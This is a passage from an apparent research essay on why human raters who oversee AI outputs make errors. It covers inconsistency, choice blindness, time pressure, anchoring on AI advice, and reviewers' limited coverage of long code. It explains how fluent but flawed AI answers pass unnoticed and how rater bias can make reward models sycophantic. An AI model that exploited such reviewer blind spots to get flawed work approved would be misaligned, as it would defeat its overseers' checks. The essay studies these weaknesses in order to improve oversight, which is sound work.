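The less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more permissive, which suggests that their errors are patterned and not just noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median for consistency, the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

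The 13 points are the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although Ghafouri and colleagues present them in their abstract as the change in mean ratings after filtering. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

Ordinary noise could also explain part of the gap. On a scale that stops at 100, ratings of a very harmful request can err much further down than up. Suppose two raters' impressions of a request both average 95, with a standard deviation of 5 points for one rater and 20 for the other. If both record anything above 100 as 100, their average ratings will be about 95 and 89. The noisier rater looks more permissive but isn't. On harmless requests, noisy raters should instead look stricter, so comparing the two kinds of request would help separate noise from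 real permissiveness.

Even if noise is the whole explanation, a developer who averages these ratings will underestimate how harmful the worst requests are, and adding more raters of the same kind won't correct this. The developer also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters beforehand, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

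### Choices that people don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. For each worker, four of these pages secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

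The justifications suggest that fewer than 91% of the swaps fooled people completely. On 21% of the swapped trials, participants praised something that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. On 34.5%, they described the answer they originally chose, so they apparently remembered it but didn't notice or mention the change. Another 35.5% of the justifications were too vague to trace to either answer. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not the one they had selected.

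The experiment is good evidence that people held many of these preferences weakly, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong or that they leaned in the same direction. Rating platforms don't normally swap answers, and professional ones often keep both answers in view throughout.

Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels on 56.1% of pairs. If they and the original raters were equally accurate on every pair and made independent errors, each group would be correct on about 67% of pairs, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.64. If the two groups shared some of their errors, both must be less accurate than that, because shared errors also count as agreement.

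Wu then tested which wrong labels affect a reward model most. Wu started with a model trained on the original labels of a large preference dataset, then retrained it with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing labels at random changed the model's preference on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps changed 23%, and reversing those with the smallest gaps changed 40%. Errors concentrated on close calls thus changed about twice as many preferences as the same number of random errors.

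But Wu reversed all of those close calls. Raters with weak preferences would get about half of them right by chance, so this part of the experiment shows the effect a strong shared bias would have, but not that raters have one.

### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Shared working conditions might bias raters in the same direction as well as correlate their random errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse and suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of ratings come from stressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If unaffected raters are evenly split, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to its Bradley-Terry score. The rise is the same whether or not the raters'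 errors are correlated.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happens to people who compare AI answers. Most of the documented strain comes from related work, such as content moderation, and the percentages are illustrative. The hypothesis can still be tested, because it predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing material. However, only companies with private records of each rater's work can check this.

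Outsiders can test whether trained models are more validating on prompts about distress than on other prompts. A positive result would be weaker evidence, because a company might have chosen that tone deliberately.

### Ratings that have no correct answer

Hits and false alarms exist only if raters can be right or wrong. AISI assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in theory know. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* objected that for many questions, nobody has the true answers needed to measure a judge's error rate.

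Sometimes a correct answer exists but nobody can determine it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI alignment research includes many tasks without clear evaluation criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed. A safety assessment may be badly misleading in ways no reviewer can detect, so if reviewers approved it, nobody would know to count the approval as a miss.

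Differing preferences are a more serious problem for signal detection theory. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Neither user is mistaken, so rejecting the answer is neither a hit nor a false alarm, and d′ is undefined. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision.

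A developer can define the correct answer by adopting a written rule or an expert panel's verdict. The rater's d′ then measures agreement with that rule or verdict, which may have little to do with noise. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Suppose a rater applies their own standard perfectly, and it matches the panel's on 80% of flawed outputs and 80% of sound ones. Their hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of 1.68, the same as a moderately noisy detector could have.

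Asking for each verdict again would distinguish this rater from a noisy one with the same two rates. This rater would give the same verdict every time, whereas the noisy rater would repeat a verdict only 68% of the time, assuming the noise is independent each time.

Thurstone's law can still describe preferences, but it can give an answer the same value in very different situations. If a hundred raters split 50–50, the law gives both answers the same value. The raters might all be indifferent, divided into two camps with strong opposing preferences, or clicking at random. A developer might build different models for the two camps but should throw away the random clicks.

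Asking raters to judge the same items again would identify the camps, because their members would make the same choices each time, but it would not distinguish indifference from random clicking. Most widely used RLHF datasets contain too few repeated ratings even to identify the camps.

### Whether the theory can absorb a shared lean

Supporters of noise models can reply that their models already allow for shared errors. If raters approve outputs too readily, modelers can set a stricter criterion for flagging for all of them. If a particular kind of output misleads raters, modelers can shift the evidence which that kind of output produces. When a correct answer exists, signal detection theory can describe all the errors above in this way.

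It can do so almost too easily. Let b be the amount by which fluency lowers the evidence of a flaw, in sound and flawed outputs alike. With the criterion at k,

hit rate = Φ(d′ − b − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−b − k)

The errors depend only on the sum b + k, so a shift in the evidence and an equal rise in the criterion produce identical errors. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* describes the same ambiguity in vision experiments. The theory locates the criterion relative to the evidence, so researchers can't tell which one moved without a direct measure of the person's internal state. If fluency hides flaws but leaves sound outputs unaffected, the change looks like a loss of d′ instead. A researcher who gives every kind of output its own d′ and k can fit any pattern of errors, but only after seeing it.

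The reply becomes a prediction when someone measures a bias in one task and uses it to forecast choices in another. Suppose single approvals show that d′ is 1.5 and that fluency lowers the evidence of a flaw by 1. In comparisons, raters should then pick a plain, sound answer over a fluent, flawed one 64% of the time, compared with 86% when both answers are plain. The calculation adds no new parameters, so raters' actual choices could clearly contradict it. If they still picked the sound answer 86% of the time, fluency would seem to affect only the standard they apply to single answers.

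A result of 64% would support the forecast but wouldn't show why raters favor fluent answers. Fluent answers may look sounder to them, or they may choose the more fluent answer when they can't decide. Research on optical illusions faces the same problem. According to *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children*, when people say which of two circles is bigger, their answer may reflect what they see or how they decide. Morgan and colleagues proposed a forced-choice method designed to separate the two.

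Signal detection theory can predict some biases before anyone has observed them, because those biases follow from noise. When raters know that flaws are rare, the theory predicts a stricter criterion for reporting one. On a scale that stops at 100, it predicts that noisier raters will give lower average scores to the most harmful requests. Similarly, in the bounded-optimality models, a preference for crossing in front of faster cars follows from poor eyesight, although this explanation is incomplete.

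Predicting other leans requires a hypothesis about their cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that reward models will become more sycophantic when raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, because people favour answers that agree with them. Signal detection theory could express the size of that effect as a shift in evidence, but the theory alone gives no reason to expect the effect.

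Developers can also use statistical models to look for biases that nobody anticipated. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, jointly estimates whether each label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent bias. But no analysis of the ratings alone can reveal a flaw that every rater misses, so developers also need some outputs with known flaws.

Giving raters more time would test the reply more sharply. If fluency always gives the same false reassurance and time only reduces noise, the single rater in the table would miss more fluent flaws as time increased, catching 43% in half the time, 40% in the full time and 31% in four times as long. But if raters rely on fluency because they haven't had time to check the content, more time should reduce that reliance and raise the hit rate. The finding that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks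 became denser suggests that this reliance does depend on workload. Signal detection theory can fit either result, so a forecaster needs evidence about how time changes raters' reliance on fluency.

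## What time limits do to people's judgments of text

Time pressure could harm a rater's judgments in several ways. It could make the evidence noisier, which would lower sensitivity (d′) and change nothing else. It could move the criterion. Or it could change which cues raters use, for example if they stop checking facts and go by how well an answer reads.

These possibilities would produce different errors. If hurry only adds noise, raters will miss more flaws and flag more sound outputs. If it moves the criterion, one kind of error will grow much more than the other. If it changes the cues raters use, the extra errors will occur mostly where the easy cue misleads, such as in fluent answers with false claims. Supporters of noise models mainly expect raters to lose sensitivity, while people who think raters make the same errors expect the cues to change.

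The clearest evidence comes from people's judgments of news headlines. Fact-checkers have already established which headlines are false, and each takes only seconds to read, so one person can judge dozens.

### Headlines in six seconds

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge 32 headlines each, half true and half false. The headlines looked like Facebook posts, with a picture and a source. One group had no time limit. The other had six seconds per headline, and anyone who overran lost the five-pence bonus for a correct answer. The pressure was fairly mild, since the median response time in a pilot without a limit was 6.9 seconds.

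Accuracy was 72.7% without a time limit and 69.6% with one. Sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17, a loss clearly larger than chance would produce. Response bias was −0.39 without the limit and −0.34 with it. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.02 to 0.13, so the time limit changed the bias only slightly, if at all.

Sultan and colleagues treat a true headline as the signal. Treating a false headline as the signal makes comparison with raters easier, because judging a headline false then means flagging it. Sensitivity stays the same, and their bias figures become the criterion, c. The negative values mean that these readers flagged headlines readily. For headlines people had not seen before, the estimates imply that readers without a time limit caught 87% of the false ones and wrongly doubted 37% of the true ones. With the limit, readers caught 82% and wrongly doubted 40%. Both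 kinds of error increased, as the noise account predicts.

The loss of sensitivity can't yet be used to test the square-root rule, because Sultan and colleagues don't report how long the two main groups typically took. Sensitivity under pressure was 0.81 of its unhurried value, which the rule would predict if people had taken 66% as long. If unhurried people took 6.9 seconds, as in the pilot, those under pressure would have taken about 4.6 seconds. If the first three seconds went on reading and only the rest on gathering evidence, they would have taken about 5.6 seconds. Both figures are plausible under a six-second limit.

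### Whether hurried readers adjust their cut-off

The results allow a test of the criterion. People with poorer evidence should rely more on their prior expectations. The unhurried readers behaved as if false headlines were 1.75 times as common as true ones, or as if believing a false headline were 1.75 times as bad as doubting a true one. Readers with the same expectation or the same weighting of errors, but a lower d′, should flag headlines even more readily.

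A simpler possibility is that hurried readers keep the same cut-off in the raw evidence despite the extra noise. Because c measures the cut-off in standard deviations of the noise, c would then shrink towards zero in proportion to d′.

| What the hurried readers do | Expected c | Expected change in c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the best use of the poorer evidence | −0.48 | −0.09 |
| Keep the same c | −0.39 | 0 |
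| Keep the same raw cut-off | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Observed | −0.34 | +0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) |

The ideal adjustment lies outside the observed range, while both simpler rules fit. These readers seem to have discriminated less well without compensating for it.

This makes a large difference to forecasts about raters. In the earlier example of raters who move their criterion 44% of the way to the ideal position, halving the time cut the share of flaws they caught from 45% to 24% and left false alarms at about 4%. That forecast assumed they readjust when the time changes. If they keep their raw cut-off instead, they catch 47% of flaws and wrongly flag 13% of sound outputs. Sensitivity falls equally in both cases, but the developer gets many more missed flaws in the first and many more rejected sound outputs in the second. The results of the headline experiment favour the second forecast, although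 nobody told its readers how common false headlines were, and the bonus gave both errors equal weight.

### Whether hurry strengthens easy cues

Sultan and colleagues also measured two influences that might grow when people are rushed. People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, the myside bias that Gawronski and colleagues describe in their review, and this bias was equally strong with and without the time limit. People were also far more likely to believe headlines they said they had seen before. Familiarity moved the criterion slightly less with the limit (1.33 standard deviations) than without it (1.50).

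If hurried people were relying more on familiarity, its effect on their judgments should have grown. Sultan and colleagues suggest that hurry may have made the headlines feel less easy to process, or left too little time for people to recognise them. Noise alone could also explain the result. An effect of constant size looks smaller when measured against more noise, and the loss of sensitivity would by itself reduce 1.50 to about 1.22, which is just inside the range consistent with the data. However, people reported familiarity only after they had judged each headline, so some may have called a headline familiar because they had just decided it was true.

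Bago, Rand and Pennycook's conclusion in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020) seems to conflict with this. For their main experiment, they recruited 1,012 people and used political headlines. One group first judged each headline within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then saw it again and could reconsider with no time limit or memory task. A separate group judged each headline once, with no constraints.

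After reconsidering, people believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones. The change was the same whether or not a headline suited their politics, so thinking longer made people more accurate without making them more partisan. In the comparison with the separate group, time pressure again raised belief in false headlines, but it also lowered belief in true ones that didn't suit people's politics.

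A small loss of sensitivity and a small shift of the criterion can together produce an effect on false headlines alone, although such an effect looks like a change of criterion, or of cues, rather than noise. Noise makes people doubt more of the true headlines, a stricter criterion for doubting makes them doubt fewer, and the two effects cancel. Converted from log-odds to standard deviations, the estimates of Bago and colleagues imply that d′ was about 0.2 lower and the criterion about 0.1 stricter for quick answers than for considered ones. Sultan and colleagues found a loss of 0.26 and a shift of 0.05, with a range that includes 0.1, so the two experiments agree more closely than their titles suggest.

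The design of the earlier experiment also makes the cause of its result uncertain, because people gave their quick answers under both a deadline and a memory task, and their considered answers after a second look at the same headline. For politically unwelcome headlines, people who had first given a quick answer were less accurate on reflection than people who had judged only once. A rater who reviews a snap judgment may therefore remain less accurate than if they had not rushed.

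Repetition is another easy cue: people tend to believe statements they have met before, perhaps because repeated statements are easier to take in and so feel truer. A fluent but wrong AI answer might feel truer for the same reason. In three laboratory experiments with trivia, people accepted repeated statements 5 to 11 percentage points more often than new ones. Giving some participants only about a second, or less, to answer after each statement ended did not strengthen this effect. The combined data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure made no difference as if it increased the effect of repetition.

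The hurried participants in those experiments were also no worse at telling easy true statements from false ones. They had already read or heard the whole statement when the clock started, and had probably begun to judge it. So a time limit on answering may do little harm if people have enough time to read.

### Advice that arrives before or after a judgment

People who check an AI's recommendations can also rely on those recommendations when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. The experiment was designed to validate a measure of reliance. It assumed that people rely more on tools when they have less time, for which the paper cites seven earlier works. The experiments on AI advice show that whether they do depends on when the advice appears.

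In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed an imaginary alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them, and participants chose one of several medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

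In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timers or with timers that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the scores below, an inferior medicine earns half a point.

| Help from the AI | Average time | Average score | Agreement with inferior or wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86 s → 44 s | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 s → 41 s | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
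| Advice after an initial answer | 79 s → 55 s | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

In each cell, the first figure is without time pressure and the second is with it. Only the increase for people who saw the advice first was clearly larger than chance would explain. The AI's advice kept overall scores up because it was usually good, but people who saw the advice first accepted far more of the AI's mistakes.

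If bad advice is the signal, agreeing with it is a miss. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people rejected the best advice, so nobody can calculate d′ and c from the published figures. But the scores show little sign that people also rejected more good advice, as they would have if hurry had only added noise. The extra agreement with bad advice affected about 7 puzzles in every 100, which is enough to explain the whole loss of 3 points per 100.

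In their first experiment, with 159 people, they did not find a reliable increase. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked under time pressure kept their faster habits after the timers were removed. A developer who relaxes a deadline may therefore not immediately regain the earlier quality of judgment.

Less time can also make people follow an AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people made an initial decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of shortening the initial look varied with the task.

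*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, suggests that anchoring may explain such results. People start from whichever answer came first and move away from it as they think, so with less time they stay closer to it. Time pressure therefore makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice if they saw it first, and to keep their own answer if they formed that first.

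The drift-diffusion model can represent anchoring as a head start for one side. Suppose early advice moves a judge's running total one unit towards accepting it. Evidence then moves the total in the right direction by an average of 0.5 per second, with the usual noise. When time runs out, the judge chooses whichever side is ahead. With four seconds, the judge rejects 69% of bad advice and 7% of good advice. With one second, the judge rejects 31% of bad advice and still 7% of good advice. Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 and c rises from 0.5 to 1, whereas c would be zero at both time limits without the head start.

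Anchoring could explain why the criterion hardly moved for headlines but apparently moved for advice, since the headlines came with no suggested verdict. If so, forecasters could check in advance what a rater sees first, and would expect a reviewer who sees another model's score before reading an answer to lean towards that score more when rushed. Anchoring does not fit all the results, because people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment who answered before seeing the advice did not follow bad advice less under pressure. The experiment did not separate the time for their first answer from the time for revising it, and a hurried first answer may be easy to abandon.

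Time pressure may similarly lead experts to rely more on an AI's estimate. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran, and the image blurred before the countdown ended. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

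The experts were also expected to show more confirmation bias under pressure, by favouring AI estimates close to their own mistaken ones, but they showed less. They seem to have relied less on their own earlier view and more on the AI's. However, the scale counts any difference between an expert's two estimates as movement, even movement away from the AI's figure. If hurried estimates vary more between sessions, the average could rise even if the experts gave the AI no extra weight.

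### When more time doesn't help

Extra time can improve a judgment only if people spend it on the evidence. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to study conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

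With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began alone, and their memory of the documents, but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in all conditions, so asking them whether they had enough time would probably not have revealed the problem.

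The same 20 minutes helped one group a lot and another hardly at all. Writing an essay is a different task from approving an answer, but the result is a problem for any rule that converts minutes directly into sensitivity. A rater who reads a persuasive AI explanation first may resemble the group that barely benefited, and would then gain less from a longer time limit than the square-root rule predicts.

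### Fast people and hurried people

Many datasets record how long raters took, but comparing quick judgments with slow ones doesn't show what a deadline would do. The raters chose their own speed, and a quick rater may be careless or skilled, or may have had an easy item.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 251 people made 1,999 judgments. For each one, they read two short opinion pieces on remote work and picked the one they thought a human had written. All the writers had access to the same chatbot, but some had been warned that software would check their work for AI text. Judges picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.

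In the slower three-quarters of judgments, judges favoured the warned writer 55–57% of the time. In the fastest quarter, made in under 10.6 seconds, they did so 48% of the time, close to chance. The site made judges wait ten seconds before choosing, so the fastest apparently chose within about half a second of being allowed to. Each pair displayed 300 words, which would take over a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so these judges can't have read both passages, and some may have been clicking at random. These percentages are not error rates, because there was no correct answer.

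*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports a similar pattern for pictures. Its 165 users identified 54% of the images correctly overall. Their quick answers were near chance, and their slower ones were more accurate. Users again chose their own pace, so the slower users may have been trying harder.

A fast rater can also be a good one, so a developer who discards the quickest ratings may lose a useful rater. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) recorded the times of seven people who each compared 60 pairs of stories. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest person, an English major who read professionally, typically got through two 450-word stories and six ratings in under two minutes. Yet leaving out that person's ratings changed the results no more than leaving out those of some much slower people.

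Taking longer does not guarantee better judgments. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to an AI's wrong recommendations.

### Experiments that vary the time for judging AI outputs

To find out what a time limit does, experimenters have to assign different limits at random. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) did this for AI-generated images. People saw a real or AI-generated picture for a set time and judged which it was. Accuracy on AI images rose from 72% at one second to 82% at twenty, while accuracy on real ones levelled off at about 77% by five seconds. With an AI image as the signal, these figures give the following sensitivities:

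| Viewing time | d′ from the accuracy figures | d′ if all noise is independent | d′ if 47% of the noise repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 seconds | 1.48 | 2.61 | 1.54 |
| 10 seconds | 1.58 | 3.69 | 1.61 |
| 20 seconds | 1.65 | 5.21 | 1.65 |

The square-root rule predicts more than four times the sensitivity at twenty seconds as at one second, but sensitivity rose by only 42%. The formula for partly repeated noise is much more accurate. With the repeated share set at 47% to match the one-second and twenty-second results, it predicts the two values in between to within 0.06. If the formula holds for longer times, no amount of looking would raise d′ above 1.70.

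At one second, 43% of the AI images were misjudged by most viewers. At twenty seconds the share was 17%, and unlimited time did not lower it further. More time therefore removed many of the shared errors as well as some of the noise, but it did not help with the remaining images. The criterion barely changed, from 0 to −0.09.

No published experiment appears to have done the same for raters of AI-written text or code, randomly assigning them to different time limits and using samples with flaws known in advance. Researchers do set time limits for such work. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's answer by searching online. But everyone had the same limit, so the results can't show how many more errors people would have made in 10 minutes.

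## Where judging text and code differs from judging a vehicle

Until someone tests raters of text or code under different time limits, predictions of their errors have to rely on results from better-studied tasks, such as crossing a road or glancing at a picture. Those results apply only if the tasks are alike in the ways that matter for the theory. Reading differs from watching a car in several of those ways, probably the most important being that a reader has to search for the evidence.

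### Unread lines

A pedestrian gets better evidence about an approaching car every moment just by watching it. The drift-diffusion model also assumes that evidence arrives steadily.

If one line of a program out of hundreds is faulty, there is usually no sign of it in the others, so a reviewer's evidence barely changes until they reach the faulty line, then rises sharply. Pedestrians also have to look for a car, and in the virtual-reality experiment it appeared only when people turned their heads, but they could then see the whole car in one look.

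A shorter time limit may therefore cause errors by reducing coverage, the share of a text or program that the rater has examined when they decide. Suppose an AI writes a 400-line program with one flaw, which is equally likely to be on any line. A rater who reads 100 lines, and always recognises the flaw if they see it, will miss it 75% of the time, and getting better at recognising flaws would not help.

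These numbers are realistic for code review. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises reviewers to read fewer than 500 lines an hour and never more than 400 lines at once. At 500 lines an hour, 100 lines take 12 minutes and 400 take 48.

Coverage grows in proportion to time until the rater has read everything, whereas the square-root rule predicts slower growth in sensitivity (d′) with no end point. To compare them, suppose the rater also flags 5% of programs on mere suspicion, having found nothing. A rater who follows the square-root rule, and who has the same hit and false-alarm rates at 12 minutes, would do as follows at other time limits:

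| Time | Lines read | Flaws caught, coverage model | Flaws caught, square-root rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 50 | 17% | 19% |
| 12 minutes | 100 | 29% | 29% |
| 24 minutes | 200 | 53% | 46% |
| 48 minutes | 400 | 100% | 70% |

Halving the time hardly separates the two models. An experimenter who wants to know which is right should give raters more time, not less.

The models' predictions differ even more for groups. If ten raters all start at the top and read 100 lines, they will all catch a flaw in the first quarter of the program and all miss one anywhere else, so ten are no better than one. If each reads an independently chosen quarter, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 6%, so at least one finds it 94% of the time. Four raters who divide the program between them would always find it. Raters can therefore make the same mistakes because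 they read in the same order, even if they share no taste or prejudice.

Averaging ratings works well under the noise model but badly under the coverage model. On average, only 2.5 of the ten independent readers will see the flaw, and the chance that a majority see it is 2%. The developer could instead reject a program whenever anyone objects, but if each rater flags 5% of sound programs on suspicion, ten raters will together flag 40% of them. The developer can solve this by having objectors point to the faulty line, so that someone else can check it quickly.

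Some flaws are visible only when two separate lines are compared. One function might return a price in cents while another, 300 lines later, treats it as dollars, and each looks fine alone. In a 400-line program, a rater who reads 100 lines at random will read both of the relevant ones only 6% of the time, and ten such raters will catch the flaw 47% of the time. Four raters who divide the program might read every line between them and still miss the flaw if no one reads both lines.

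### Telling unread flaws from unclear ones

The two models also predict ROC curves of different shapes, so confidence ratings can help to tell them apart. Let g be the coverage and f the share of programs that a rater flags on suspicion. Then

hit rate = g + (1 − g)f

false-alarm rate = f

As the rater becomes readier to flag, f rises from 0 to 1 and the hit rate climbs from g to 1 in a straight line. The bell curves of ordinary signal detection theory give a bowed line instead. With g at 25%, the area under the straight line is 0.625, and an ordinary noisy detector with the same area has a d′ of 0.45. They compare like this:

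| False alarms | Hits, coverage model | Hits, noise model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% |
| 30% | 48% | 47% |
| 50% | 63% | 67% |
| 80% | 85% | 90% |

The gap is largest for cautious raters. Under the coverage model, a rater who objects only when certain still catches a quarter of the flaws, because seeing a flaw makes them certain.

A researcher who calculates d′ from a single pair of rates could wrongly conclude that a rater has become much less sensitive. If the rater flags 1% of programs on suspicion, d′ is 1.68. If they flag 50%, it is 0.32, even though they have read the same lines with the same skill.

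Confidence in wrong approvals can also help distinguish the coverage model from signal detection. Under the coverage model, someone who approves a flawed program without reading the flaw should be exactly as confident as someone approving a sound one. A noisy detector should be less confident when approving a flawed program, because the flaw raises at least some suspicion. If an approval counts as confident when the evidence of a flaw is below the average for sound programs, the square-root rater at 12 minutes will be confident in 53% of correct approvals but only 20% of wrong ones.

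The ROC test is weaker if flaws vary a lot in how obvious they are, because the bell curve for flawed outputs is then wider, which raises the cautious end of the ROC curve. If the bell curve is wide enough, the ROC curve can match the straight line at false-alarm rates of 1% and 50%. At 10%, the curve predicts a hit rate of about 41% and the line predicts 33%, so an experimenter would need a few hundred flawed programs to tell the two apart.

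### Where reviewers look

Software engineers have studied reading order directly, mostly with code written by people. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues tracked the eyes of five graduate students as they reviewed six C programs, each containing one planted defect (*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*). The students usually skimmed the whole program before concentrating on parts of it, and they looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Those who skimmed too briefly tended to take longer to find the defect.

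The programs had only 12 to 23 lines, so a rater under time pressure would probably still see every line but have less time to think. In a 400-line program, some lines are far more likely to go unread.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, ran an experiment on longer code. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. The reviewers set their own pace and did not know about the defects.

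| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A discount rule that left out one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command, which led to a wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the defect in the discount rule were 64% lower when it came last. For the missing command, the difference could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, about three-quarters of the reviewers said position had not affected whether they found each defect.

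The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so the square-root rule predicts a d′ about 16% lower for the last file. That would explain the drop from 61% to 36% only if d′ was about 4 for the first file, far higher than people reached with headlines or pictures. The discount result therefore favours coverage as the explanation. But 39% and 48% of reviewers missed a defect in the first file, and unread lines are unlikely to explain most of those misses, because reviewers had the file on screen for more than eight minutes on average.

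Larger studies of real projects point the same way, though more weakly. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers can review before a project accepts them. Files shown later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that, across 330,343 pull requests, the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

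That is a small rise for such a long list. Each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut them by 60%. If comments reflected careful reading, and careful reading prevented bugs, neglected files should have been much more likely to have bugs. However, more than half of all files counted as having had a hidden bug, so the measure probably includes many problems that a reviewer could not have caught. Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, perhaps because complicated files get more comments and need more fixes.

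According to Safari Books Online's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes at first, but their ability to find defects drops sharply after 60 to 90 minutes. The coverage model predicts the steady early progress for a program with many flaws. The later drop could come from tiredness or from having found all the easy defects.

#### Code that carries an AI label

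*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, June 2026) is an eye-tracking study of how people review code that they believe an AI wrote. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but in two of the files, one or two passages had a label saying a chatbot wrote them, along with the supposed prompt. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

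Reviewers spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label. The increase was about 5 seconds (33%) for a 6-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage, with hardly any difference for very short passages. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points did not change (estimated effect 0.01, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers were no more thorough, although many reviewers said they had been.

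Jump length is a rough measure of thoroughness, since a reviewer can read in small steps and still skip half the file. More seriously, the study did not measure whether anyone found the faults the researchers had planted. Under the square-root rule, 60% more time should raise d′ by 26%, but under the coverage model the extra time should have no effect if reviewers had already read those lines. It could make detection worse if reviewers spent less time on unlabelled code as a result.

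The result does show that reviewers partly choose how long to look, and that a label can change how long they do. Whether it makes them look more or less may depend on the task. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) found that programmers looked less at code from GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, than at code from a human partner, but they were writing programs with it, not reviewing someone else's.

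An urgency label can also redirect attention. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six Java patches at their own pace. They put more visual effort into patches marked high priority, but the label did not affect which patches they accepted. The details are uncertain because one passage of the method section describes a different experiment, and a priority label is also very different from a deadline.

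### Seeing a flaw without recognising it

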